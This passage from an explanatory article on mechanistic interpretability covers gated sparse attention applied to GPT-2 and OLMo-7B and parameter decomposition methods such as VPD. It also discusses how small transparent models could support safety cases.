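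### Sparse attention after training

Draye and colleagues left the weights dense and removed links between tokens instead. In ordinary attention, a token takes at least a tiny share of information from every token available to it, because the shares are never exactly zero. They added a gate to each link, which is open with probability

$$\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q_i \cdot k_j}},$$

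where $q_i$ is the query of the token that receives information and $k_j$ is the key of the token that provides it. A closed gate blocks the link completely. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss at or below a target. If the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases automatically, and if the loss is above it, the pressure eases.

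| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links that stay active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The loss is therefore slightly higher than before, enough to lower the typical probability of the correct token by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo-7B. For a text of 64 tokens, 0.22% amounts to fewer than ten links per attention head, so most tokens receive nothing from a typical head.

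In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of letters. Explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. The 9 heads showed the familiar *induction head* pattern of finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what came next. With sparse attention, tracing how features influence one another took several minutes per prompt instead of several hours.

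OLMo-7B has 7 billion parameters, far more than any model Gao's team trained. But the method simplifies only attention and leaves the MLP layers as dense as before. The texts were also short, especially for GPT-2, so it is unclear whether such a small share of links would be enough for a long document.

### Splitting dense weights into components

Parameter decomposition doesn't try to give each neuron fewer connections. It writes a dense weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, of which only a few matter on any one input. Each piece reads a single direction in its input and writes along a single direction in its output:

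$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

The vector $v_c$ determines what piece $c$ reads, and $u_c$ determines where it writes.

We can try this on the dense toy network that scores cats and cars. Its first layer has eight nonzero weights, which split into two pieces:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

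The first piece sums whiskers and fur, then adds twice that sum to neuron A and the sum itself to neuron B. The second sums wheels and windows and adds that sum to both neurons. The cat score is A − B, so the first piece contributes 2 − 1 = 1 for each cat part and the second contributes 1 − 1 = 0 for each car part. The network therefore has a cat piece and a car piece, although both neurons respond to cat parts and car parts.

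We could also have split the matrix into its two rows, one for each neuron. The pieces would still add up exactly to the matrix, but a picture of a cat would need both of them, whereas it needs only one in the first split. Parameter decomposition looks for pieces such that each input needs as few as possible. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) also aimed for pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes that first method as impractical because it took too much compute and depended too much on its settings.

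In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a later version, VPD, to a whole language model with 67 million parameters. VPD uses an adversary to check whether the supposedly unneeded pieces can be removed. Its pieces often extend across several attention heads. Two of them, for example, together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also report that VPD used its pieces more efficiently than transcoders did, and that they could change the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand.

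In a post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), VPD's developers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A comment on the post by Bushnaq and colleagues points out a likely difficulty. If many circuits in a layer are active on every token, the method can't easily tell them apart, because it relies on different inputs using different pieces of the network.

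Two other teams had trouble with VPD on larger models. When Yan and colleagues used its original version to replace one matrix of GPT-2, the model's predictions weren't accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They showed a language model four passages on which one of VPD's pieces was active and a fifth from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Both teams were testing VPD against their own methods, so they may not have found its best settings.

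Cao and colleagues' method scored 62% on the same test. It learns a sparse description of the model's activations and uses that description to select which pieces are on for each token. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD relies on the model's final predictions, which many later layers also affect. The tests included one matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

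But Cao and colleagues left out VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces can be removed in different combinations, because adding it had mixed or negative effects. Their pieces are easier to describe, but there is less reason to think they match the model's own mechanisms. Chughtai and Bushnaq's objection to sparse autoencoders could also apply to the pieces, because they are tied to a sparse description of activations.

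### What small transparent models could be good for

Since sparse models are unlikely to replace frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest two other uses. The first is to build a series of sparse models, up to about the capability of GPT-3, and study their mechanisms. If the same mechanisms recur in sparse and dense models of every size, researchers would know what to look for in a frontier model. This would be a major project because sparse training needs so much compute.

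Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. Largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starts. But those tokens may simply be hard to predict, whatever mechanisms a model uses. The induction heads that Draye and colleagues found are better evidence, because researchers had already found them in ordinary models. However, Sheng and Fu found that the main connections in their dense and sparse models' circuits overlapped only about as much as expected by chance. Gao's and Bushnaq's teams have both studied how a model closes brackets, so comparing the mechanisms they found would be one direct test.

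The second suggestion is to explain less of the model, by bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Such an explanation could support a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. How much work this approach saves depends on how narrow the behaviour is. Deceiving someone may draw on much of what a model knows about people and the world, while closing a string requires only the opening quotation mark.

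Yan and colleagues cite an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott for the concern that a large model may have no compact explanation that people can understand. If so, a complete circuit could be accurate and still too large to read. Gao and colleagues accept that this is possible. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and think that people may need AI systems to make sense of them.

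The disagreement matters less for someone who needs only a partial explanation. The explanation of the bracket counter, for example, left out some of what the model does but still predicted two kinds of mistake. But a partial explanation is much weaker evidence that a model will never do something dangerous, because the part left out may matter in a rare case. For this reason, Yan and colleagues recommend using their circuits alongside tests of the model's behaviour, not as a guarantee of safety.
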